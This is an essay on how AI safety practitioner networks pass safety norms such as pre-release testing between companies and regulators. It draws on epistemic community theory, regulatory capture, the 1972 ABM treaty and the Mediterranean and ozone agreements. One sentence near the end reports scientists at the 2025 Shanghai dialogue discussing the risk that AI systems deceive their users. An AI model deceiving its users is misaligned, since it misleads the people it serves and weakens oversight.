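# How practitioner networks carry safety norms between AI companies and regulators

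## Practitioner networks, epistemic communities and regulatory capture

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety are spread across a fairly small number of companies, government bodies, universities and charities, and many of them know one another. A practitioner network is a group of such people who do the same kind of technical or policy work in different organisations and stay in contact. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a developer should do to limit harm, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. These networks matter for regulation because specialists often follow a safety norm before any legislature takes it up. Officials who want to turn a norm like pre-release testing into a rule have to learn how the testing works, and many of the people who can teach them work for the companies the rule would bind.

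Norms pass between companies and governments by three routes. Professional forums are the easiest to observe. A January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced a list of AI principles that several thousand researchers signed. More than a dozen sets of principles from other groups followed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Ties between former colleagues are less well documented. The founders of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had worked together at its rival OpenAI, so some senior people at the two companies once shared an employer. The third route is job moves. Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, in 2024.

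Two bodies of theory disagree about whether these networks help or harm regulation. Political scientists who study international agreements have argued that expert networks help governments understand problems they would otherwise mishandle, while economists and lawyers who study regulation have argued that close contact with an industry leads officials to serve it. Both describe much the same people, specialists who know things officials don't and have easy access to them.

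### How experts influence governments

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, gave the more hopeful theory its standard form. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members share four things:

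1. values, meaning principled beliefs that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out how a policy would lead to a result;
3. tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, a set of common practices that they direct at those problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

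A group must have all four features to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole share methods and a body of knowledge but no common set of values to pursue, so they are a profession rather than an epistemic community. A group of Keynesian economists working for a particular set of policies could qualify. Epistemic communities are harder to distinguish from interest groups, which also have values and a policy aim. Haas distinguished them by how they respond to contrary evidence. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. Withdrawing would be hard for anyone, and harder still for an expert employed by a firm with a stake in the outcome.

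Haas's causal chain begins with uncertainty, which arises when a government can only partly estimate the consequences of its choices or when its success depends heavily on what other governments choose. A crisis often exposes this uncertainty because it upsets routines and leaves leaders unsure even of which policy would serve their own political interests. Leaders then want an explanation of how some physical or social process works, which neither raw data nor guesses about a rival's intentions can provide.

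Experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes and likely effects, tracing links with other issues, and helping a government work out its interests. They also narrow the options, since politicians rarely choose a course that their advisers have shown to be unworkable. Haas acknowledged that governments seek advice for mixed reasons. A minister may want to justify a policy she already favours, or to have somebody share the blame if it fails. He thought that experts called in for such political reasons still sometimes move policy towards goals the politicians had not intended.

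The last step is institutionalisation, in which members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees and the secretariats of international bodies, and bring their reading of the problem into procedures and briefings. Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", but once an office has a budget and a rulebook, the ideas can remain after the original carriers leave. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (1992), the closing article of the journal issue that Haas edited, attributes experts' lasting influence mainly to the institutions they help to create.

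Showing that experts changed a decision is much harder than showing that they took part in it. The studies in Haas's volume, on subjects from whaling to trade in services, identified the members of a community and their beliefs, traced their dealings with decision-makers, and looked for credible alternatives that the experts' influence had ruled out. The studies relied largely on two comparisons. One followed policymakers in a single country over time, ideally before, during and after the experts' active period. The other compared countries that had an active expert group with countries that did not. If policy shifted only where and when the experts were active, their influence is a plausible explanation.

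I would be wrong to read more than plausibility into that, because governments do not acquire expert groups at random.

A government that already leans towards a policy may recruit the experts who advocate it. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) notes that the US government first selected the arms control experts whom Emanuel Adler, in Haas's volume, credits with shaping the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A comparison between countries would pick up that earlier preference along with the experts' effect. For AI, it would also be hard to find countries the experts had not influenced. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) observes that by May 2024 officials in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had all voiced concerns that began with AI safety specialists. That leaves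 few governments for comparison.

In the same volume, John Ikenberry identified a limit to the theory. He studied the British and American Keynesian economists who helped negotiate the Bretton Woods agreement on the postwar monetary system. They persuaded their governments, but in Haas's summary, Ikenberry found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the political fight. From this and earlier studies, Haas concluded that expert networks influence the form of particular policies, but that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences. If the same holds for AI, methods for testing a model should pass from specialists to governments more easily than rules about who may build the most powerful systems, over which large commercial and military interests conflict.

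Twenty years after Haas, Cross revised several parts of the theory. She argued that uncertainty is normal in international affairs, so experts are always at work and a crisis does not guarantee that anyone will listen to them. She also disputed the view of experts as outsiders who petition the state, since many hold government posts that give them direct access to decisions. Her main hypothesis was that a community's influence depends on its internal cohesion, which she proposed to measure by the selection and training of members, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. She held that informal meetings in small groups do the most to build that culture. Shared former employers and regular forums provide such meetings.

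Member states' ambassadors to the European Union work under instructions from their capitals and have incentives to bargain hard. Cross found that their common culture holds them back, and that they tend instead to promote the benefits of joint action to their own governments. Senior military officials whose instructions would break a consensus often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. Cross treats this as evidence of a strong community, but a minister at home might conclude that the envoy had changed sides.

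### How regulators come to serve an industry

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He observed that the state can help a firm in ways that no market can: by subsidising it, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Firms therefore seek regulation and offer politicians votes and resources in return. They tend to win out over the public because each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses too little to bother finding out about it.

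Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete much. Weight limits protect roads, and road quality did affect them, but the limits also matched the interests of farmers and railways. A costly safety requirement for AI developers could work in a similar way if large companies can afford it and new entrants cannot. The requirement could still be a good one, but the large companies would have a reason to support it that has nothing to do with safety.

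In Stigler's account, officials respond to rewards. James Kwak, a legal scholar who wrote about the financial regulation that preceded the 2008 crisis, described officials who sincerely believe they are serving the public but still adopt the industry's view of what the public needs. He called this cultural capture and said it works through identity, status and relationships. Regulators are more likely to adopt positions that come from people they see as members of their own group. They also defer to people they regard as superior in wealth, learning or social standing, and find it easier to accept an argument from someone they know and will meet again.

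The conditions for all three are easy to find in AI. A government tester with a doctorate in machine learning may think of herself more as a researcher than as a civil servant. The companies build the most capable models and pay salaries that no ministry can match, and AI policy experts interviewed by Kevin Wei and colleagues named cultural capture through status as one of the risks. The tester may also have shared an office with the person whose model she is now examining. These conditions could lead to capture without any bribery, but they don't show that it has happened.

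Suppose this tester calls her former colleague about a model's oddly low score on a hacking test, and he tells her that a fault in the test software kept the model from using its tools. He is right, and she might have waited months to learn this from a published report. Later in the call, he says that hacking tests are too crude anyway to justify delaying a release. She may believe this too, because she trusts him, but it is his employer's interest presented as a technical judgement. A rule that cut off their contact would have blocked both this claim and the technical correction.

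Haas acknowledged that ties within an expert community let members compare information and find moral support for unpopular beliefs, but also discourage them from recanting those beliefs later. He accepted that funding and career prospects affect what specialists study, but thought it went too far to dismiss all technical advice as a product of such pressures. He cited atmospheric scientists in industry who stuck to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross answers, suspected that members of these communities may simply be pursuing their own personal or professional interests.

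Motives are hard to observe, so it is more practical to examine the advice. If someone with no ties to the companies or the regulator can check it and reach the same result, the evidence supports the advice, even if it reached the regulator through a friendship. Honest mistakes should also sometimes favour the companies and sometimes go against them, so a regulator whose errors keep favouring the companies has a problem, even if everyone involved is sincere.

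### Whether AI safety specialists form an epistemic community

Writers on policy use Haas's term "epistemic community" loosely. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found about 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 article, and reported that few of them identify a community by the four shared beliefs in his definition. Writers more often use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

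Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied the term to AI safety in an ethnography, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Ahmed presented as work in progress at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They studied four sites: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. They found that several overlapping communities had merged into one, whose members drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of risks to human survival. The sites reinforce one another. A student might meet the ideas in a campus reading group, follow the community's career advice into a job at an AI company, and keep reading its forums for research to apply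 at work. Because members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, the researchers expected them to keep influencing how the world discusses AI.

Ahmed and colleagues published their ethnography in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in their introduction to the issue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to constrain what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. The ethnography therefore has a critical setting, but readers need not share that criticism to accept its description of forums, forecasts and prizes. More important here, Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which covers only half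 of Haas's test. They also asked how the community maintains itself, not whether it changed any particular policy.

Whether the field meets Haas's first criterion, shared values, depends on where one draws its boundary. Nearly everyone in it wants to prevent harm from AI. But *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining AI safety as preventing such harm is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that were both presented as promoting safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination, bias and unintended harm in ordinary use, while California's bill SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object",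 an idea loose enough that different groups can use it to cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. That counts against shared values across the whole field, but it also suggests that a norm can spread without them.

Causal beliefs divide along the same line. The people Ahmed and colleagues describe see advanced AI itself as a possible threat to human survival, while researchers who study hiring algorithms or automated welfare systems trace harm to institutions' ordinary use of these tools. Both camps have a causal theory, but Ahmed and colleagues seem to have had only the first camp in mind.

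The evidence is weakest for the third criterion, common tests of validity. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's aims and behaviour compatible with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. All four papers on adversarial testing and robustness reported worst-case results, but the six on training from human feedback and on the inner workings of models did not. Navaie coded the sample alone, and with only ten papers the true rate of independent verification could be as high as about 28%. Still, the split over worst-case results suggests that specialists within one field do not yet agree on which tests a safety claim must pass before they accept it.

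In May 2024, Frazier could not tell whether the AI safety community was a movement or a collection of people with somewhat vague concerns. If the community has a common policy enterprise, it is probably testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Haas regarded collaboration in the absence of material interests as strong evidence of an epistemic community, but some AI safety specialists are building the products in question. Frazier takes their presence as a reason to listen, since they understand the technology and have the most to lose from onerous rules. Stigler's theory implies that this stake also gives them the most reason to steer the rules.

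A core group whose members worry about catastrophic risk thus comes fairly close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community, but it falls short on shared tests of validity. The wider set of people who test models, write company policies and advise governments does not meet the definition, so "practitioner network" is the better name for them.

The core group's closeness brings a risk of uniform thinking. Navaie, summarising the ethnography, links that risk to close-knit networks, shared jargon, and heavy reliance on trust and reputation in a small group with outsized influence on policy. He also cites a critic who fears that deference to status could stifle new ideas. This is close to one of Kwak's mechanisms, but it operates among researchers before any regulator is involved. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential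 risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and that in leaving behind academia's problems they may have lost some of its strengths.

Navaie's remedy is a code of eight research norms. Among other things, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures and conflicts of interest, disclose any privileged access to models, and commission at least one independent and hostile replication of each major safety claim. The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and dispute a claim, so that acceptance depends less on who made it. Navaie does not promise that a system which passes is safe. In a trial of the scoring method on eight papers, a second coder scored three of them and largely agreed with the first. The trial shows that people can apply the code, but it provides little evidence on whether the code would improve research. The code would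 not change who enters the field or whom they listen to, but it would make it safer for a regulator to accept a friend's claim, because strangers could check it.

Four questions help to separate the spread of knowledge from capture when a safety norm passes between companies and governments:

1. What norm moved? The answer has to name the duty, who owes it and when, since organisations can agree on the word "safety" and mean different obligations.
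2. Who carried it? This covers the people, their employers at the time, and whether they met through a forum, an old workplace or a change of job.
3. Would it have moved without them? A public crisis, a government's existing preference or a company's commercial interest might have produced the same rule, and Haas's comparisons over time and between countries are the main way to find out.
4. What did it gain or lose on the way? A norm may pick up legal force or outside checks. It may also suffer dilution, when it keeps its name while its duties become weaker, vaguer or easier to change, and then it matters who wanted the change.

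## Arms control experts and the 1972 treaty on missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each from defending its whole territory against the other's nuclear missiles. Each government thus made the unusual promise to leave its own cities open to attack. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the idea to a network of American strategists and scientists who had worked out its basis by about 1960. In his account, the US government adopted their theory, Soviet experts and officials learned it from Americans, and the treaty grew out of it. This follows Haas's causal chain from uncertainty to institutionalisation. The case is distinctive because nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had no experience against which to check the experts' models.

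### How a missile defence could make war more likely

Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If A attacks B's missile bases without warning, it destroys 700 missiles, and B fires the other 300 at A's cities. That would ruin A, so A has little reason to attack. B has little reason to launch early, because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. But if A builds a defence that can stop 300 warheads, it could attack first and block B's retaliation.

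| Warheads that reach A's cities | B fires first | A attacks B's bases first, then B fires |
|---|---|---|
| A has no defence | 1,000 | 300 |
| A can stop 300 warheads | 700 | 0 |

The defence leaves A better off in both columns, yet it makes war more likely. B's leaders know that if they wait for an attack, the defence will stop all their surviving missiles, so in a crisis they have a reason to launch early. A's leaders know this too, and they also know that striking first would reduce the number of warheads that hit A from 700 to none. Strategists call this crisis instability. In calmer times, B can restore its ability to retaliate by building 300 more missiles, because 600 would then survive A's attack and 300 would get past the defence. A may respond with more interceptors or missiles of its own, which starts an arms race.

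These invented numbers are too favourable to the defence, since no system of the 1960s could have stopped every warhead it aimed at. But B only has to fear that the defence might work, and military planners tend to assume that a rival's equipment works.

Most senior American officers found such theories odd. In a passage Adler quotes, the historian Marc Trachtenberg wrote that they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and perhaps not defend its own cities even if it could.

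### From study groups to government posts

Many of the people who developed this theory were economists and mathematicians at RAND, a research corporation funded by the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. Thomas Schelling, an economist, treated the nuclear standoff as a bargaining problem in which both sides wanted to avoid the worst outcome.

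Others were physicists and engineers who had worked on radar or the atomic bomb in wartime laboratories and later advised the government. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how the United States could protect itself. He later wrote that its conclusions convinced him that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American forces.

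The theory reached a wider public in the autumn of 1960, when the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control. An enlarged book version followed in early 1961, and its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out. Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* that year.

Adler found that this community consisted of several factions with some common ground. Some of the scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control only as a temporary measure, while many strategists expected nuclear weapons to stay and wanted to make them less likely to go off. Both groups opposed the analysts who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. They also had to compete with campaigners for total disarmament and world government. Members of the community agreed, roughly, that the two superpowers shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and could serve that interest by negotiating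 over weapons while remaining rivals.

That minimum did not settle the question of missile defence. Donald Brennan edited one of the field's founding books in 1961 and later became a prominent advocate of defending cities. Wohlstetter also testified in favour of a missile defence system in 1969. Cross's hypothesis that cohesion gives a community its influence does not fit this case very well, because the network contributed to a treaty even though some of its best-known members disagreed with the policy.

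Many of these people entered government because of John F. Kennedy's election. Wiesner became the president's science adviser in January 1961. Henry Rowen left RAND that year to become a deputy assistant secretary of defence. From 1961 to 1963, Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which studied missile defence. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, which gave arms control a staff and a budget. Halperin arrived later and was a deputy assistant secretary of defence by 1967.

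Experts also moved out of government. Herbert York, a physicist who had been the Pentagon's research chief until 1961, returned to academia and in 1964 published an article with Wiesner arguing that technology could not solve the problem of national security. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called the article "outrageous". York and Wiesner were much harder to dismiss because they had worked in government and knew what the weapons could do.

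Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, came to believe that the United States and the Soviet Union were each building weapons in response to the other's. In January 1967 he brought past and present science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs to meet President Lyndon Johnson, and they told Johnson that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work. The experts had persuaded McNamara, but Johnson still wanted something to show Congress before an election. That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska, and justified it mainly by the threat from China.

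### Meetings with Soviet scientists

American experts at first expected the theory to persuade Soviet officials by logic alone. They tried this in technical talks in the late 1950s, with little success. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts noted that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the theory.

The Pugwash Conferences were a slower route. They began in 1957 as meetings of scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical. Later that year, after further informal meetings, he had become more sympathetic, and two Americans who knew him credited those meetings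 with the change.

Contacts made at Pugwash led to smaller gatherings. From 1965 the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty ran a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that met for ten years. Soviet officials attended its meeting in December 1967. The Soviet scientists had personal and institutional links to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and to the officials who set arms control policy. Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credited the scientists with helping to change their government's position and so contributing to the treaty. Kubbig (1998), using archival sources that historians had not systematically examined, likewise found that the Pugwash conferences mattered as a forum for communication, but also that they had limitations.

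Soviet leaders also heard the argument directly from the US government. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained to Premier Alexei Kosygin why defences would intensify the arms race. Kosygin, by most accounts, replied that defending one's people was moral and attacking other people was not. By the time formal arms talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet side was willing to negotiate limits on defences.

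The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area each. The treaty gave the experts' idea legal force, but its exceptions were based more on existing hardware than on theory. The Soviet Union already had a defence around Moscow, and the United States was building one around missile silos in North Dakota.

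### Whether the treaty needed the experts

Cost is the simplest rival explanation. Defences were expensive, and Soviet leaders hoped to move the savings into the civilian economy, a motive Adler himself lists. A government can want a mutual limit to save money even if it has no view on crisis instability. But the two explanations overlap, because the experts also argued that an attacker could overwhelm a defence more cheaply than the defender could enlarge it.

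Military parity is a stronger rival explanation for the treaty. Soviet leaders wanted an agreement that recognised the two countries as equals. They also believed that the Americans had a technological lead, which gave them good reason to ban a race in defences that they could expect to lose, and they worried about new American missiles that could each carry several warheads. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration combined three aims in the ABM negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. If so, some of the people who approved the treaty supported the experts' recommended limits for reasons the experts had not given.

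Domestic politics also favoured limits on missile defence. When the army began to choose Sentinel sites near large cities, residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was mainly to protect missile silos. That August, Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tied vote. Since Congress might still end the programme, the administration had a reason to trade it away while it had bargaining value. This explanation also depends partly on the experts, because Wiesner and other scientists had supplied the senators with arguments.

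The timing and form of the treaty give Adler some support. Soviet interest in the American theory grew between 1964 and 1971, the years of the most intensive meetings, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have started the change. If the two governments had cared only about limiting costs and keeping parity, they could also have agreed to equal defences at a fairly high level. A near-ban on defending the population makes most sense if at least one of them thought such defences dangerous or useless.

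In his book *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that Soviet scientists who had met Americans at the Pugwash conferences significantly influenced their government's decision on the 1972 treaty. A later case study re-examined his evidence to judge whether unofficial diplomacy is worth funding. It found strong evidence that the meetings changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, but only weak evidence that those scientists changed policy. Little direct evidence survives of what they told their leaders. The Soviet government did use the language of stability, but it may have done so because the Americans would understand it.

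The case study treats two explanations of the treaty as about equally likely. In one, Soviet technical advisers had all lost faith in missile defence by the time of the talks, and the leadership traded something it thought worthless for a diplomatic success. In the other, some optimism about the technology remained, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. Its author later said that the Pugwash meetings were probably not necessary for the treaty, because hard bargaining might have led Moscow to accept an American proposal anyway, but still thought they had made a very significant contribution. That judgement seems too confident if there is an even chance that Soviet leaders would have agreed without the warnings. Pugwash is also famous partly because a treaty followed it, so it is weak evidence of how often such meetings succeed.

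The experts' influence is better documented on American policy than on Soviet policy, because the people who developed the theory held the relevant American posts. On the Soviet side, they probably made an agreement easier to reach and helped shape it.

In theory, the treaty's limits on defences should have removed one reason to build more warheads, but the Soviet stockpile continued to grow quickly after 1972. In a 1985 article, "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?", Schelling described something close to dilution when he complained that negotiators had turned to counting weapons and had lost interest in whether the weapons made a first strike tempting.

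### Who paid for the advice

Nearly all of these experts depended on the defence establishment in some way. The Air Force funded RAND. Experience in a wartime weapons laboratory, or on one of the summer studies that the military commissioned, helped scientists become government advisers. Advisers also needed security clearances to see the data, so outsiders could rarely check what they said. In Project Charles, an early study, twenty or more physicists recruited from MIT considered the air defence of North America. They concluded that a defence against Soviet bombers was feasible and that the government should build one promptly. A sceptic might suspect that the military contract influenced these conclusions.

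Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported the missile defence system, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence or consulted part-time for the government opposed the system. He had an interest in making the debate look one-sided, but if he was roughly right, many of the government's own consultants were arguing against one of its largest weapons projects.

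RAND may have depended on the Air Force, its main customer, in a subtler way. The Air Force ran the bombers and land-based missiles that the theory treated as the foundation of peace, while missile defence belonged to the Army. A theory that favoured secure offensive weapons over defences therefore suited the Air Force. This interest is a poor guide to individual opinions, since Wohlstetter supported missile defence and university physicists were among its leading critics. It may better explain which ideas could succeed. Arms control required the military to give up one programme and left most of the others alone. Disarmament would have threatened all of them, and its supporters had far less success in Washington.

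Advisers who opposed a president's projects could also lose their access. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members and consultants publicly criticised programmes he favoured.

Field tests could check the experts' advice about whether a radar could distinguish a warhead from a decoy, but no test could show whether frightened leaders would launch early. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler cites, observed that the scientists who testified before Congress separated questions that science could answer from those that required a subjective estimate. This made it easier for a senator to accept their technical advice without accepting their views on strategy.

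### What happened when political support went

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 gave the network a new opportunity. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, examined the programmes in which American and Russian scientists and weapons laboratories worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s. In the confusion of the early years, the scientists defined what each country needed and where they could cooperate. Contacts made before the end of the Cold War were among the main reasons for their early success. Their influence then declined as Russian scientists lost their resources and bureaucratic interests deepened existing divisions in the community.

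The treaty lasted thirty years. *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in a Russian Perspective* (2011), a history thesis from the University of Bergen, attributes the growing strain on it to differing approaches to arms control, political circumstances, and the development and spread of technology. The last exposed a gap in the original theory, which concerned two very large arsenals. A small defence against a country with a few missiles would not necessarily threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but Russian planners could reasonably fear that it would grow.

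The experts no longer agreed about missile defences. Pugwash (2002) published papers from a workshop on the subject that it held in Como, Italy, on 6–8 September 2001. One contributor, Walter Slocombe, who had recently been the Pentagon's policy chief, argued that limited defences could be compatible with stability. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, as the treaty allowed. In 1999 the State Department had absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the experts' institutional home since 1961.

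Russia received a short treaty on offensive weapons in 2002. A team of young specialists interviewed people connected with those negotiations, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability* reports their view that the treaty was something of a consolation prize. Because the norm on missile defences had been institutionalised, it lasted well beyond the careers of most of the people who devised it, but a single government could still end it by sending a letter.

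### Lessons for military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew on this history to ask whether states could restrain military uses of AI. He reached three conclusions:

- When norms become institutions, they can slow or counter the spread of a weapon.
- Organised communities of experts can effectively catalyse arms control. Here he relied on Adler's work.
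- Many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that arise from their own complexity, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

It is fair to say that the experts "catalysed" the 1972 treaty if that means they sped up an agreement that governments already had other reasons to want. The case is less encouraging for weapons that look useful to both sides. Maas accepted that nuclear weapons and AI differ in key ways. An obvious difference is that satellites could count large radars and missile launchers but cannot show what software a drone is running. Eoin Micheál McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a wider dispute over the comparison. Some analysts find it a useful guide to strategic competition, while others think it distracts from what is new about AI.

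The closest present-day counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing meeting recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross. Yao signed the statements from all three meetings, and repeated contact of this kind seems to have changed minds in the 1960s.

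Chinese and Western researchers already read each other's papers, so the Dialogues probably add less new contact than Pugwash did in 1957. Their influence will depend more on whether participants can reach senior officials, as the Soviet scientists could. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a similar point about turning scientists' findings into policy, and warns that policymakers can co-opt supposedly independent experts or blame them. As of March 2026, the latest meeting listed by the Dialogues (IDAIS) was in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. Hinton, Yao and other scientists discussed the risk that AI systems will deceive their users, and called for urgent international cooperation.

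## Scientists and industry engineers in the Mediterranean and ozone agreements

Peter Haas developed his theory of expert influence by studying environmental treaties, first for the Mediterranean Sea and then for the ozone layer. In both cases scientists could measure the damage, a check that the missile strategists of the 1960s never had. In the ozone case, governments also gave engineers from the companies that used the harmful chemicals a formal role in assessing how soon the world could stop using them.

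### Marine scientists in Mediterranean ministries

In the early 1970s the countries around the Mediterranean were putting untreated sewage, factory waste and oil into a nearly enclosed sea. Some of them were enemies, yet sixteen governments adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975, and its legal part, the Barcelona Convention, followed in 1976. Haas traced the plan from 1972 to 1987 in an article, *Do regimes matter?* (1989), and a book, *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). He gave much of the credit to a network of marine scientists and officials of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

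UNEP needed data on pollution in the Mediterranean that every government would trust, so it paid laboratories around the whole basin to monitor the water and gave instruments and training to those in poorer countries. This support also won UNEP allies among the scientists. A marine biologist in Alexandria, for example, now had equipment, foreign colleagues and a subject on which her own government wanted advice.

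These people carried the norm that governments should control pollution from the land as well as from ships. The plan's designers had worried mainly about oil. Gabriela Kütting, writing in the *International Journal of Peace Studies*, notes that in the mid-1970s researchers knew too little about waste from the land for the first protocols to cover it. By 1980 governments had signed a protocol on land-based sources that covered rivers, airborne pollution and coastal outfalls.

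Some of the scientists then took posts in their own governments, often in new environment agencies, where they drafted laws and pressed other ministries to carry out the plan. Haas found that countries where these scientists had firm influence did more at home than countries where they had little, although both groups signed many of the same documents. France, Greece and Israel were among the plan's strong supporters. Algeria and Egypt are better evidence of the scientists' influence, because both governments came to support the plan as ecologists and marine scientists gained influence in their administrations. Algerian leaders had previously suspected that pollution control was a way for rich countries to stop poor ones from industrialising. Egypt set up an environment agency in 1982, and Algeria passed a general environmental law in 1983.

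The scientists' appointments may have resulted from the policy change rather than caused it. Algeria also got a new president in 1979, shortly before its policy shifted. For France and Greece, European Community law is a rival explanation, since it required members to control water pollution regardless of their marine biologists' views. According to Kütting, the drafters of the 1980 protocol chose its list of substances from Community legislation and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. Community law can't account for the changes in Algeria and Egypt, which were outside the Community, so Haas's case is strongest there.

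Haas measured whether governments supported and complied with the plan, while Kütting, who asked whether it could make the sea cleaner, was much less impressed. The 1980 protocol set no emission limits or deadlines, and its members promised only to adopt guidelines "progressively". The early protocols dealt with dumping and accidental spills but left out the oil that tankers routinely discharge when they load and unload. In 1985 the governments named ten priority targets for the next decade but did not write them into the legal agreements. A protocol on offshore drilling took nearly ten years to negotiate, with the oil industry heavily involved, and Kütting found no clearly defined standards in it either.

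So the norm gained a treaty, a budget and a staff, but it had few precise duties to begin with. Kütting's criticism may be a little harsh, since getting Israel, Syria and Egypt to share data was an achievement. Still, a researcher who counts new agencies and signatures will tend to find that experts succeeded, because those are the easiest things for experts to obtain.

### From a hypothesis to binding cuts

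Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics, because these gases don't burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability also made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then do the same to another ozone molecule. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer.

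Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but American consumers reacted anyway, and sales of CFC sprays had plummeted by 1975. The United States banned nearly all such sprays in 1978. The ban covered about half of the country's CFC use, the half that was cheapest to give up, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). Britain, France and Italy resisted similar bans. ICI, Britain's largest CFC producer, was also the country's largest industrial firm.

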